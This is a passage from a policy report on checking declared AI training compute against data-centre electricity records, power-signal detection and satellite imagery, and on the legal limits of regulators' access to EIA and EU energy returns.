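Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The gap between the highest and lowest energy matters because a dishonest operator can run the declared work with little energy, claim that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work. The idle-power allowance covers uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

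On the A100, declared 16-bit work used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden 8-bit work used as little as 0.51. In the worst case, where every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once and h is 0.42, the hidden share is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. In tests with matched energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues achieved a hidden share of 0.41.

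The limit falls to 0.34 if the regulator can observe the chip's clock speed and repeat the declared work on its own hardware. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble part of a real language model, since the 0.51 figure came from multiplying zeros. Excluding the idle power of a cold chip lowers it to 0.059.

Even 0.059 would be too much at a large site. The H100s at a 100 MW site could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at peak speed, and 5.9 per cent of that is 1.3 × 10^26, still above the American threshold. This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from single A100s and there is no version of the formula for a whole facility. An honest operator with complete logs should leave much less unexplained.

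### What hourly readings add

Hourly readings from the utility let a regulator limit the comparison to the days of a declared run, which is decisive at a 1 GW site, as the table above shows. The readings also show when the site's consumption rose and fell.

According to Heim and colleagues, large training jobs tend to keep their chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks, whereas demand from human users usually follows the time of day. Six weeks of constant full power at a site described as serving customers would therefore need explaining.

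Constant power draw at most suggests training, because a site can also keep inference constant by filling quiet nights with bulk jobs that no user is waiting for. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Small training runs are also hard to detect. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, an average of 150 kW, which would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation of a 100 MW site.

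Hourly readings may be most useful for checking job logs. When a fault stops a job that occupies half of a 100 MW site, the site's power draw should fall by tens of megawatts until the job restarts, and the developer's log should show a stop in the same hour. Over a long run, a genuine log would match the utility's record at dozens of these interruptions, and a company inventing a log would have to reproduce all of them. The comparison depends on timing, so it works even if the regulator's conversion from energy to compute is wrong.

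### The rhythm of a training job

Power readings taken much more often can reveal the training process itself. In each step of a large job, all the chips process their share of the data, then exchange results so that each can update the model in the same way. Power use is high during the calculation and drops during the exchange. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

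These swings affect how operators plan their power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which operators had only about 3 per cent of their power capacity to spare during training, because the servers all peak at once. About 21 per cent was spare during inference, when the servers peak at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a meter at the edge of a site could detect the rhythm. They simulated sites using an existing model of training power, in which a step takes about one second and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. The power used by a 100 MW job would therefore swing by about 30 MW every second. They had to build their own model of inference. Fluctuations from separate inference servers partly cancel out, so their total grows only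 with the square root of the number of servers. The swings of a training job grow in direct proportion to the number of chips, which makes the largest jobs the easiest to detect.

Searching for one fixed frequency does not work well, because overheating chips and congested networks change the length of the steps. The researchers instead divided each five-minute record into overlapping 16-second frames and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. A program then used a technique from passive sonar to look for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from frame to frame.

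With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training jobs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. To do this, it needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it detected only 33 per cent. Billing meters and control-room readings are far too slow, which leaves only the fastest of the substation instruments described earlier.

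A one per cent false-alarm rate per record would cause about three false alarms a day at each site, because a site produces 288 five-minute records daily. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining the records. Their combined test raised three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days without a large training job. At that rate, a regulator monitoring 1,400 sites, about as many as the EIA expects to answer its proposed survey, would wrongly flag about two sites a day.

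These rates are promising, but they come only from simulation. Measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, and the researchers have not yet been able to test the method on a multi-chip cluster with an external meter. A real site may also contain other equipment whose power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. A single A100's power controller produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, which is inside the range the program searches, and servers that process bulk requests in synchronised batches might do the same.

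The largest jobs may also cycle too slowly for the program, which searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters might process 16 million tokens in each step. At six operations per parameter per token, 16,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about six seconds per step, or 0.17 cycles a second. A regulator could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but the published detection rates would not apply.

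The method shows that training is probably under way but not how much compute it uses, so it is most useful at a site whose operator says it only serves customers. At a declared training site, the regulator could in principle count the training steps. If the developer has disclosed the number of parameters and the tokens per step, the regulator could multiply these by the number of steps to estimate compute without using energy data. For the six-second example, the estimate would be about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days.

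### Batteries and power smoothing

Grid operators don't want a customer's demand to jump by tens of megawatts every second, so data centres have begun to install equipment that smooths it. Batteries or capacitors supply power while the chips calculate, then recharge while the chips exchange results. The load on the grid is then nearly constant, and a meter at the edge of the site misses most of the fluctuation that training causes.

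The storage needs to hold very little energy. Suppose a job draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and then 70 MW for 0.3 seconds. To even this out to a constant 91 MW, the storage has to absorb 21 MW during each 0.3-second dip, which is less than 2 kWh. The expensive part is the electronics, which must handle that much power every second for months.

In the simulations, smoothing equipment that removed half of the swing in load near the training frequency reduced the detection rate by no more than two percentage points. Equipment that removed 90 to 100 per cent of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second roughly halved the rate, to between 45 and 63 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal at the outer meter.

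Their remedy is to put a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is practical when the batteries serve a whole building or row of racks. It is harder when the storage is inside each rack, as in Nvidia's GB300 systems, where it is built into the power supplies. A regulator would then need many more meters, inside equipment that the operator controls.

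Some operators may instead keep power up during the exchange by giving the chips pointless calculations. In the example above, filling the gap completely would raise the job's electricity use by about 10 per cent, and the regulator would overestimate the training compute unless the developer disclosed the practice.

Neither method changes hourly readings much. Storage that holds a few kilowatt-hours is too small to mask the start or end of a job that uses gigawatt-hours.

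### Studies that classify workloads

Policy papers often cite a figure of 95 per cent accuracy as evidence that software can recognise AI training, although the figure comes from a different task. Ansari, for example, describes it as accuracy "in identifying AI training".

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university supercomputer with Nvidia V100 chips. Every job trained a neural network, and the challenge was to identify which of 26 types. About 42 per cent of the jobs trained variants of one image-processing network, U-Net, and only 361 trained language models. Their best baseline reached 93 per cent accuracy.

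In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised this to 95 per cent by summarising each job's whole record instead of examining one short extract. They used seven readings from each chip: its utilisation, power draw and temperature, and its memory's utilisation, temperature, used space and free space. Only one of the seven measured power, and none came from a building's meter.

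The 95 per cent figure therefore does not show how well the method separates training from inference, because the data contained no inference. It may also be too high for the task that was tested. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the 19,481 chip records at random between the training and test sets. Records from one job could then be in both sets, which would make the test easier.

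Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on once-a-second readings from the chips' own sensors, taken during training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cable so that the operator's software could not falsify the readings. Parameter updates were especially recognisable because the chip draws noticeably less power during them.

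Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but needed no examples of training. He recorded the probe's readings during the chip's declared work and flagged any later readings that differed. The table compares these studies with the simulation of a whole site.

| Study | Sample | Signal | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time | Nine on-chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, training against everything else | 3.06% |
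| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | Current in the power cable | 97% accuracy, separating training, inference and non-AI work | Not given as a single rate |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, with a small language model | Current in the power cable | Detected all 188 periods of training mixed into inference | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |
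| Kimpson and colleagues | 200 simulated five-minute records of each kind | Power of the whole site | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training | 1% per record |

The first three methods need access to individual chips, which no environmental report provides. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also worked well on chip models missing from its training data, with over 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary workloads. That is encouraging for regulators, who have to deal with new hardware. The classifier's weakness is that its readings come from the operator's own software. Probes that measure electrical current avoid this problem, but they were tested on only one chip, and a cluster might need thousands of them.

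Kimpson's approach also requires complete recordings of the declared work. When he left idle periods out of all the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which would be an obvious mistake. A less obvious mistake was to leave idle periods out of the recordings used to define normal activity but include them in those used to set the alarm level. The monitor then raised no alarms at all and missed all 188 periods of training. A regulator can catch this second mistake by running a known training job and checking that the monitor responds.

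One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a low rate for a single chip, but 10,000 chips with the same rate would produce about 1,100 an hour. A regulator would therefore have to require simultaneous alarms from many chips before acting, which is reasonable because a large training run uses many chips at once.

A classifier is also less reliable at identifying training when training is a smaller share of the workloads. Training made up more than 60 per cent of Rahman and Tajdari's runs. If it made up only 1 per cent of a cloud company's workloads, about three quarters of those that a classifier with the same error rates flagged as training would be something else. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each alarm led to a report to the authorities. An alarm, like unexplained energy use, is better treated as grounds for requesting the job logs.

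## How a training run could escape the reports

A regulator can request job logs only if it knows which developer and which sites to ask about. A run can avoid such a request if its electricity never appears in a report, appears under another company's name, or makes up too little of a site's total to attract attention. Most of the routes below are also ordinary business decisions, so a gap in the records is weak evidence of dishonesty.

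### Division among many sites

Splitting a training run across sites helps to hide it only if the sites are large. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP uses about 100 GWh on H100s, or about 10 GWh per site if the developer splits it equally among ten. That is just over 1 per cent of the year's electricity at a site that averages 100 MW, but 57 per cent at a site that averages 2 MW.

Splitting the run across sites also undermines the upper-bound test. With H100s, the test clears any site that used less than about 25 GWh, so ten sites that used 15 GWh each would all pass, even though their combined 150 GWh is enough for the run. The regulator has to apply the test to the combined electricity use of every site the developer owns or rents, but no environmental return lists them all. But the sites must exchange updates throughout the run, so network contracts or the job logs at one site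 could lead the regulator to the others.

### Training across distant sites

In conventional training, all the chips exchange results after every step, so a slow connection between two sites would leave thousands of chips waiting. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used one such method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can often provide. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 per cent with this method and 64.4 per cent with conventional training.

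Other companies have also lost little by splitting a run. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 chips at two sites roughly 1,000 km apart, and kept more than 96 per cent of the speed it had reached at one site. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters on clusters 9,000 miles apart, in the United States and Asia, with slightly better results than its baseline. But an experiment on three supercomputers produced a worse model than centralised training. These projects used different models and methods, so they don't give a single figure for the loss.

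The largest published run using this family of methods was Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That is about a twentieth of the European threshold. Companies with dedicated high-speed networks have almost certainly gone well beyond it. The technical reference page *multicluster training* lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across several clusters, and Gemini's clusters were at more than one site.

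Large companies have ordinary reasons to split up a training run. One is electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW run is technically feasible using spare capacity at 23 gas power plants, with data centres near the plants and 4,800 km of fibre connecting them. Another is reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. When the chips worked as one group, 58 per cent of their capacity did useful work, compared with 88 per cent in eight loosely connected groups.

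Microsoft has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the result as a network of sites supporting one job. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that companies keep building giant campuses even though it is hard to find enough power for them, which is some evidence that splitting a job across sites still has drawbacks.

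Splitting a run raises its total electricity use, because chips draw power while they wait. A 4 per cent loss of speed, as in Nvidia's test, would raise a run's use from 100 GWh to about 104 GWh. If a regulator can add up the electricity used at all the sites, the total will therefore be at least as high as for a run at one site. Converting that total to compute is harder if the sites have different chips, which Google DeepMind's method allows within a single run.

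### Sites below the reporting cut-off

A site too small to report files no return, so a training run split across enough small sites would not appear in the reports. On H100s, a 90-day run at the European compute threshold needs about 3.9 MW of IT capacity. Four sites just under the proposed American survey's 1 MW cut-off could supply that, as could eight just under the EU's 500 kW cut-off. A run at the American compute threshold would need 39 sites of the larger size or 78 of the smaller, before counting any efficiency lost by splitting the run.

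Much smaller sites make the run far more expensive. Rahman modelled sites that each had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, connected over ordinary internet lines. Matching a conventional run of 10^25 FLOP would take about $31 million of hardware, and distribution would make it roughly three times as expensive as training in one place. Matching a 10^26 FLOP run would take $3.8 billion. The model's efficiency figures imply that the small sites would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match 10^25 at a single site. The distributed run would therefore use nearly three times as much electricity and pass the legal threshold long before it matched the conventional run.

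These costs assume that the developer can wait up to two years. At the present rate of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months by Rahman's formula, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake anything longer. Finishing in that time would take at least five times as much hardware. The efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with up to 16 billion parameters, so they are less certain for larger runs.

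The utility still has an account for each address, and the seller of the chips knows who bought them. Rahman considers chip tracking and whistleblower programmes among the most effective countermeasures, and expects limits on internet bandwidth to fail. Legislators could also apply the reporting cut-off to an operator's total capacity instead of to each data centre. Lorica describes a similar grid rule, newly approved in parts of the eastern United States, that combines related facilities within a mile of each other once their total demand reaches 50 MW.

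### Power generated on site

On-site generation keeps electricity off the utility's meter, as xAI's turbines did, and AI companies now buy generators at very large scale. Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made the largest purchase of power generation equipment by any AI company. Lorica puts the generators' capacity at 1.7 GW and notes that their locations are undisclosed. At $3.4 billion, the generators cost $2,000 per kilowatt.

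At that price, a developer could buy enough generators for a 90-day H100 run at the American threshold, which would need about 46 MW, for roughly $93 million. The run would also need about 32,000 chips, which would cost about $800 million at the $25,000 Rahman lists for each H100. The generators would add 12 per cent to that cost. A large developer could afford this, and the generators would be worth buying regardless of their effect on reporting where the grid cannot supply enough power.

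Generators leave other records, including gas contracts, air permits and disclosures to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that the adviser on Anthropic's generator deal did not name the buyer. But an amended securities filing of 2 November disclosed that Anthropic was planning data centres with on-site gas generation and would pay for the fuel at some of them. A regulator that read the filing would know to ask for gas invoices as well as electricity bills.

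### Tenants behind a landlord's total

Colocation landlords do not name their tenants in their returns, so a developer that rents space can escape the reports without anyone making a false statement. A developer that uses 5 MW for 90 days in a building that averages 60 MW consumes 11 GWh, about 2 per cent of the landlord's yearly total. The only cost is the rent, which the developer may have intended to pay anyway.

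Outside analysts have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because rental agreements between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. But the lease names the tenant, and the landlord's invoices may show how much electricity the tenant uses.

Renting chips from several companies makes a training run's total compute harder to see. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a compute threshold. But a customer could divide its work among several providers and stay below the warning level at each. To detect this, a regulator would need to collect and add up the counts from all of them.

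### Training declared as inference

Environmental reports do not separate training from inference, so an operator can give an accurate energy total and misdescribe what the energy was for. If it attributes 30 GWh of training to customer queries, the regulator subtracts that amount as declared work and finds no unexplained energy use. This needs no extra hardware, but it does require false job logs, which the engineers who ran the training would know about.

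Even honest operators may find the boundary between training and inference unclear. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), training has changed from one large job into a range of workloads, including synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Microsoft's network moves these workloads between sites to keep the chips busy. Generating the attempts is physically inference but serves training, so two careful operators could classify the same electricity differently.

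Customers' bills can help check an operator's account of how it used electricity. Suppose an operator attributes 100 GWh to answering queries. At published estimates of 0.24 to 3 watt-hours per query, that would be about 33 billion to 417 billion queries. The operator's own measurements could narrow that range, and its billing and usage records should show how many queries it answered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests that a large AI developer would raise doubts if it said it had used $1 billion worth of computing to simulate the weather.

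Classification software is less reliable here than its published accuracy suggests. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested it on workloads that an operator has disguised, and that it becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers.

### False or late filing

A false return defeats any check that relies on that return alone. Misreporting a number is easy, and the developer's main risk is exposure. Under California's AI safety law, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier run. If an operator understates its electricity use, comparing the return with the utility's bill could also expose it. The bill is less useful against a developer that reports its electricity use correctly but understates its utilisation.

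Late filing is easier to excuse. Even an on-time European return can arrive more than fifteen months after a run. If the operator files six months late, the delay can reach nearly two years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The utility has interval readings within days, so a regulator with access to them could request them when a return is overdue.

### Training abroad

European and American energy reporting laws cover only domestic sites, so a developer that trains a model in a third country files no report on that training in either place. The developer can rent computers abroad, which may cost no more than renting them at home. Epoch AI's *data centers* includes a site in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 MW of IT capacity. A site of that size would reach the American threshold in about a week if it were filled with H100s and ran at full power.

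Trade rules give some developers another reason to train abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A Chinese developer that prefers Nvidia chips has to train outside China, even if it isn't trying to avoid reporting.

If a developer trains a model at a site abroad, the local utility, the landlord and the chip exporter all have records of the site. The regulator would normally need the foreign government's help to obtain them directly. It could also ask the developer for copies of its bills, since the developer still wants to sell its model in the regulator's market.

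### When a government helps with concealment

All the routes described so far leave a record with somebody who has no reason to protect the developer. But a government that wants to conceal a run can order utilities, landlords and fuel suppliers to withhold or alter their records. Utility data then depends on the cooperation of the government under suspicion, and agreement between several records no longer proves much.

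China is an important case because its government already collects detailed energy data. The Energy Conservation Law requires organisations that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to report their energy use annually, and the authorities can extend this duty to organisations above 5,000 tonnes. The largest energy users also have to connect their meters to a government monitoring system. At China's usual conversion rate of 0.1229 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, 10,000 tonnes is about 81 GWh of electricity, or an average of 9.3 MW. A data centre just below that level could complete eight training runs a year on H100s at the European threshold, but not quite one at the American threshold.

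In China, a new project must pass an energy-saving review before construction if its owner expects it to use at least 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent or 5 GWh of electricity a year. An average load of 570 kW reaches the electricity threshold, so the review covers sites nearly as small as those in the European database. However, the review relies on forecasts, and the owner may later change the equipment.

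Chinese officials could probably use this information to check compute declarations about as well as European officials could use their own returns. It is of little use to a foreign inspector because, although some local governments publish lists of large energy users, individual consumption reports generally stay within the administration, and state-owned companies run almost the entire grid. News about large sites can still get out. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, citing people familiar with the project rather than the company.

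### Satellite images as an independent check

A foreign government can buy satellite images without help from the country it is examining. Epoch AI combines such images with permits, company statements and news reports in its catalogue of AI data centres. The newest edition of the catalogue, *data centers*, covers 99 sites with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since much of it may be at sites below 100 MW that Epoch AI has yet to research, and most of the catalogued sites are in the United States.

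Analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. They then estimate IT power from the number and size of the cooling units. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to an undisguised site in Inner Mongolia and estimates its capacity at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Coloured image artefacts around the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, which helped the analysts estimate when each building began operating.

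At 40 per cent of its estimated 8-bit speed, Horinger could reach the American threshold in about 18 days. Satellite images cannot show whether it did. Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. Given those ranges, Horinger's IT equipment could use from 160 to 410 GWh in 90 days. The images are therefore good evidence that a large site exists and is operating, but poor evidence of how much it has computed.

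They also depend on equipment that a builder can conceal. Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon is not trying to hide these buildings, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre could choose a similar design. Epoch AI's analysts expect this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

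*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several ways of hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Underwater sites are technically feasible, but the marine construction would probably be visible from space. Underground sites are much easier to maintain than underwater ones, and builders could pass off the excavation as mining. The paper finds that ordinary-looking industrial buildings are the easiest option, because deliveries and staff movements would look normal. A finished building may be easier to detect than an underwater site, but inspectors would be less likely to notice its construction.

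Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Within a month, a site at the lower end could reach the European compute threshold, and one at the upper end could reach the American threshold. A determined state might therefore hide a site large enough to reach either.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, which gives a rough maximum for the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large is unlikely, because all the untraced chips would have to be in one place. The lower end of their range is less certain because it is based on a single study of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, and Koopmanschap and Barten say active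 concealment needs more research.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that companies supplying other specialised data centre equipment may have revealing documents, and that inspectors could visit suspicious buildings. A state that makes its own chips can control the production records as well as the electricity records, so inspectors would need access to its chip factories too.

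### Which routes are most plausible

The table ranks the routes for three kinds of developer, from most plausible (1) to least (7), based on each route's cost and how many outsiders could expose it.

| Route | Listed company | Small developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training declared as inference | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Division among many sites | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Training abroad | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| On-site generation | 4 | 7 | 3 |
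| Colocation | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| False or late filing | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Sites below the cut-off | 7 | 4 | 5 |

A listed company has auditors, investors and thousands of employees who might report a false figure, and exposure could do far more damage than any fine. The company is therefore more likely to use methods it can defend as a reasonable interpretation or a normal business decision. It can classify borderline work as inference at almost no cost, and it may already train across several sites and countries. Using dozens of tiny sites would be expensive and very hard to explain.

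A small developer probably rents its computers already, so its electricity use is hidden in a landlord's or cloud company's total. It could rent abroad almost as easily. It also has fewer employees who could expose a false declaration, and it might file late because nobody there knows the rules. But it probably has too few customers to pass off a large training run as inference, and it would struggle to pay for its own power station.

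A state can falsify the records or refuse to release them, which is easier than hiding a building. If it must admit inspectors, it could misrepresent the work at a known data centre, or build an ordinary-looking site with its own power supply. Training abroad is the least plausible option because another government would hold the records.

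## Whether a safety regulator may use the data

A safety regulator may have no right to see or act on an energy return, even when the return includes a training run's electricity use. Lawmakers often let an agency collect business data for one purpose and forbid other uses, partly because companies answer more fully when their answers can't lead to a fine. American law restricts what officials may do with the new data centre returns, while European law mainly restricts who may see them.

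### The confidentiality pledge in the American survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) plans to collect its proposed data centre form, EIA-872, under the 2018 Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Voltgrid News found the reference to the law in the agency's notice. CIPSEA applies when an agency promises confidentiality and collects data only for statistics. Officials may then use the data to describe groups, such as all the data centres in Texas, but may not use it against any one respondent.

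The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2022) forbids using identifiable data for "any administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory" or other purpose that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits. Checking one company's compute declaration against its electricity use is a regulatory purpose. Deleting the company's name would not avoid the ban, which covers any data from which a reader could reasonably infer who the respondent is. For example, a figure of 900 GWh for the only large data centre in a county would identify its operator.

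An official who wilfully discloses such data faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Suppose a safety regulator lent the EIA an analyst to study data centre efficiency. If the analyst noticed a site using far more electricity than its owner's compute declarations could explain, telling colleagues at the regulator could be a felony.

The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires the EIA to give other federal agencies company-level data when they request it for official use. CIPSEA explicitly exempts data that the EIA has pledged to use only for statistics. A separate provision lets statistical agencies exchange identifiable business records, but it covers only the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

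There are a few exceptions. The EIA may release a return if the respondent gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves. It may also pass a return to a law enforcement agency to prosecute the respondent for lying in it. That exception could apply to an operator that reported 150 GWh when its utility had sold it 210 GWh, but it would not apply to a developer that truthfully reported 210 GWh to the EIA and then gave the safety regulator a false compute figure, because the false statement isn't in the return.

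A regulator could still use statistics from the survey. The average PUE of AI sites, or the share of design capacity they typically use, would help it estimate compute from electricity use. The Act also lets agencies apply for access to the underlying records to develop evidence, and the EIA has proposed data security agreements for people who get this access. Those people could calculate an average from the records but could not report a suspicious site.

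### EIA forms that are open to other agencies

The EIA's older electricity forms are much more open. Under the instructions for Form 861, which utilities file, most answers are public and the agency may release them by company name. Parts of the form stay private until nine months after the end of the reporting year. The EIA also publishes figures for individual power plants, so the output of a data centre's gas plant could be public while the data centre's own return was closed even to other federal agencies.

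These terms matter because the EIA now has to add computing sites to Form 861. If the new version lists sites separately and keeps the present terms, a safety regulator could read each site's figures without asking for permission. If the EIA decides that site-level sales are commercially sensitive, the regulator would depend on the 1974 Act's duty to share data, which benefits only federal agencies. The American AI laws with compute thresholds are state laws, and a state official such as California's Attorney General has no right to request the data under that Act.

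The EIA has some choice over whether a safety regulator may use its data. CIPSEA allows a statistical agency to collect data for non-statistical purposes if it keeps that data distinct and tells the public beforehand. The EIA took this approach in 2024, when it tried to survey cryptocurrency miners.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

The survey would have required 82 mining companies to report their electricity use every month for up to six months. The EIA's *Supporting Statement* cites the 1974 Act and related laws, which require businesses to supply energy data, as the legal authority for the survey. The agency warned that the government could use the answers for regulation and law enforcement. It also considered publishing the electricity use and location of individual mines where mining was highly concentrated. It wanted the survey to be mandatory because its earlier attempt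 to learn about data centres through a voluntary survey of commercial buildings had failed.

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey, invite comments and then get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. On 24 January 2024, the EIA asked to skip the comments, citing an emergency. The office agreed two days later, according to *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al*, a case page by the miners' lawyers, the New Civil Liberties Alliance.

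The EIA argued that cryptocurrency mining already used a lot of electricity and had more than tripled in size since 2019. The White House science office and a group of senators led by Elizabeth Warren had recommended collecting the data. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, supported the survey because miners had no reporting standards and grid operators lacked the information they needed to plan.

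The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February, the day before the first answers were due. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) summarises the dispute over whether there was an emergency. The EIA had argued that a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining during a cold snap that had raised demand for electricity. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to cut their consumption in a cold snap.

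The EIA offered not to enforce the survey for a month, but the judge wanted a binding commitment and blocked the survey the next day. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), he found that the facts fell far short of justifying an emergency. The agency had estimated that each response would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours. The judge called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

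The parties settled on 1 March. The EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy every answer it had received. It could try again only through the normal comment procedure. DeCarolis (2024), then the agency's administrator, told the court that the agency intended to follow that procedure.

The lawsuit did not settle the main legal questions of whether the EIA may survey a single computing industry and whether it may pass the answers to enforcement agencies. The judge's temporary order depended on the lack of an emergency. He mentioned the plaintiffs' fear of losing proprietary information, but his reasoning about harm focused on the cost of compliance and the threat of prosecution.

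Outside the courtroom, the miners' main complaint was that the government had singled them out. In the Texas Blockchain Council's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024), the council's president called the survey an attack on "a legitimate industry for political purposes". Rowe (2024), in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, reported that the plaintiffs accused the agency of giving in to political influence. AI companies could make the same accusation if officials rushed out a survey of AI developers after an alarming incident.

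The EIA has been much more careful with data centres than it was with the miners. It began with voluntary pilots and is taking comments on Form EIA-872 before seeking approval. The form would cover every kind of data centre above the size cut-off, not just one industry's, and the agency expects it to take far longer to complete than the half-hour it estimated for the miners. The confidentiality pledge addresses the miners' fear of disclosure.

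Adding questions about AI could weaken this legal position. ARI, the advocacy group that wants mandatory reports, has asked Congress to require separate figures for training and inference. Those figures might be more useful for checking compute than the rest of the form. But a question that matters mainly for AI would make it easier for developers to argue that the survey had a purpose other than energy statistics. The EIA's legal position would be stronger if Congress required it to ask the question.

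### How European returns became confidential

Article 5 of the European Commission's 2024 regulation on data centre reporting requires the Commission and the Member States to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The Commission may see every return, and each Member State may see those from its own territory. The article classes all the site figures as commercially sensitive, which gives officials grounds to refuse requests for them under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information.

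The regulation's preamble bases the clause on the Energy Efficiency Directive, which lets operators withhold from publication any figure that trade secret law protects and says that the European database should be public "on an aggregated level". The clause is broader than that exemption because it requires officials to treat every figure for a site as confidential, including its floor area, whether or not the figure is a secret.

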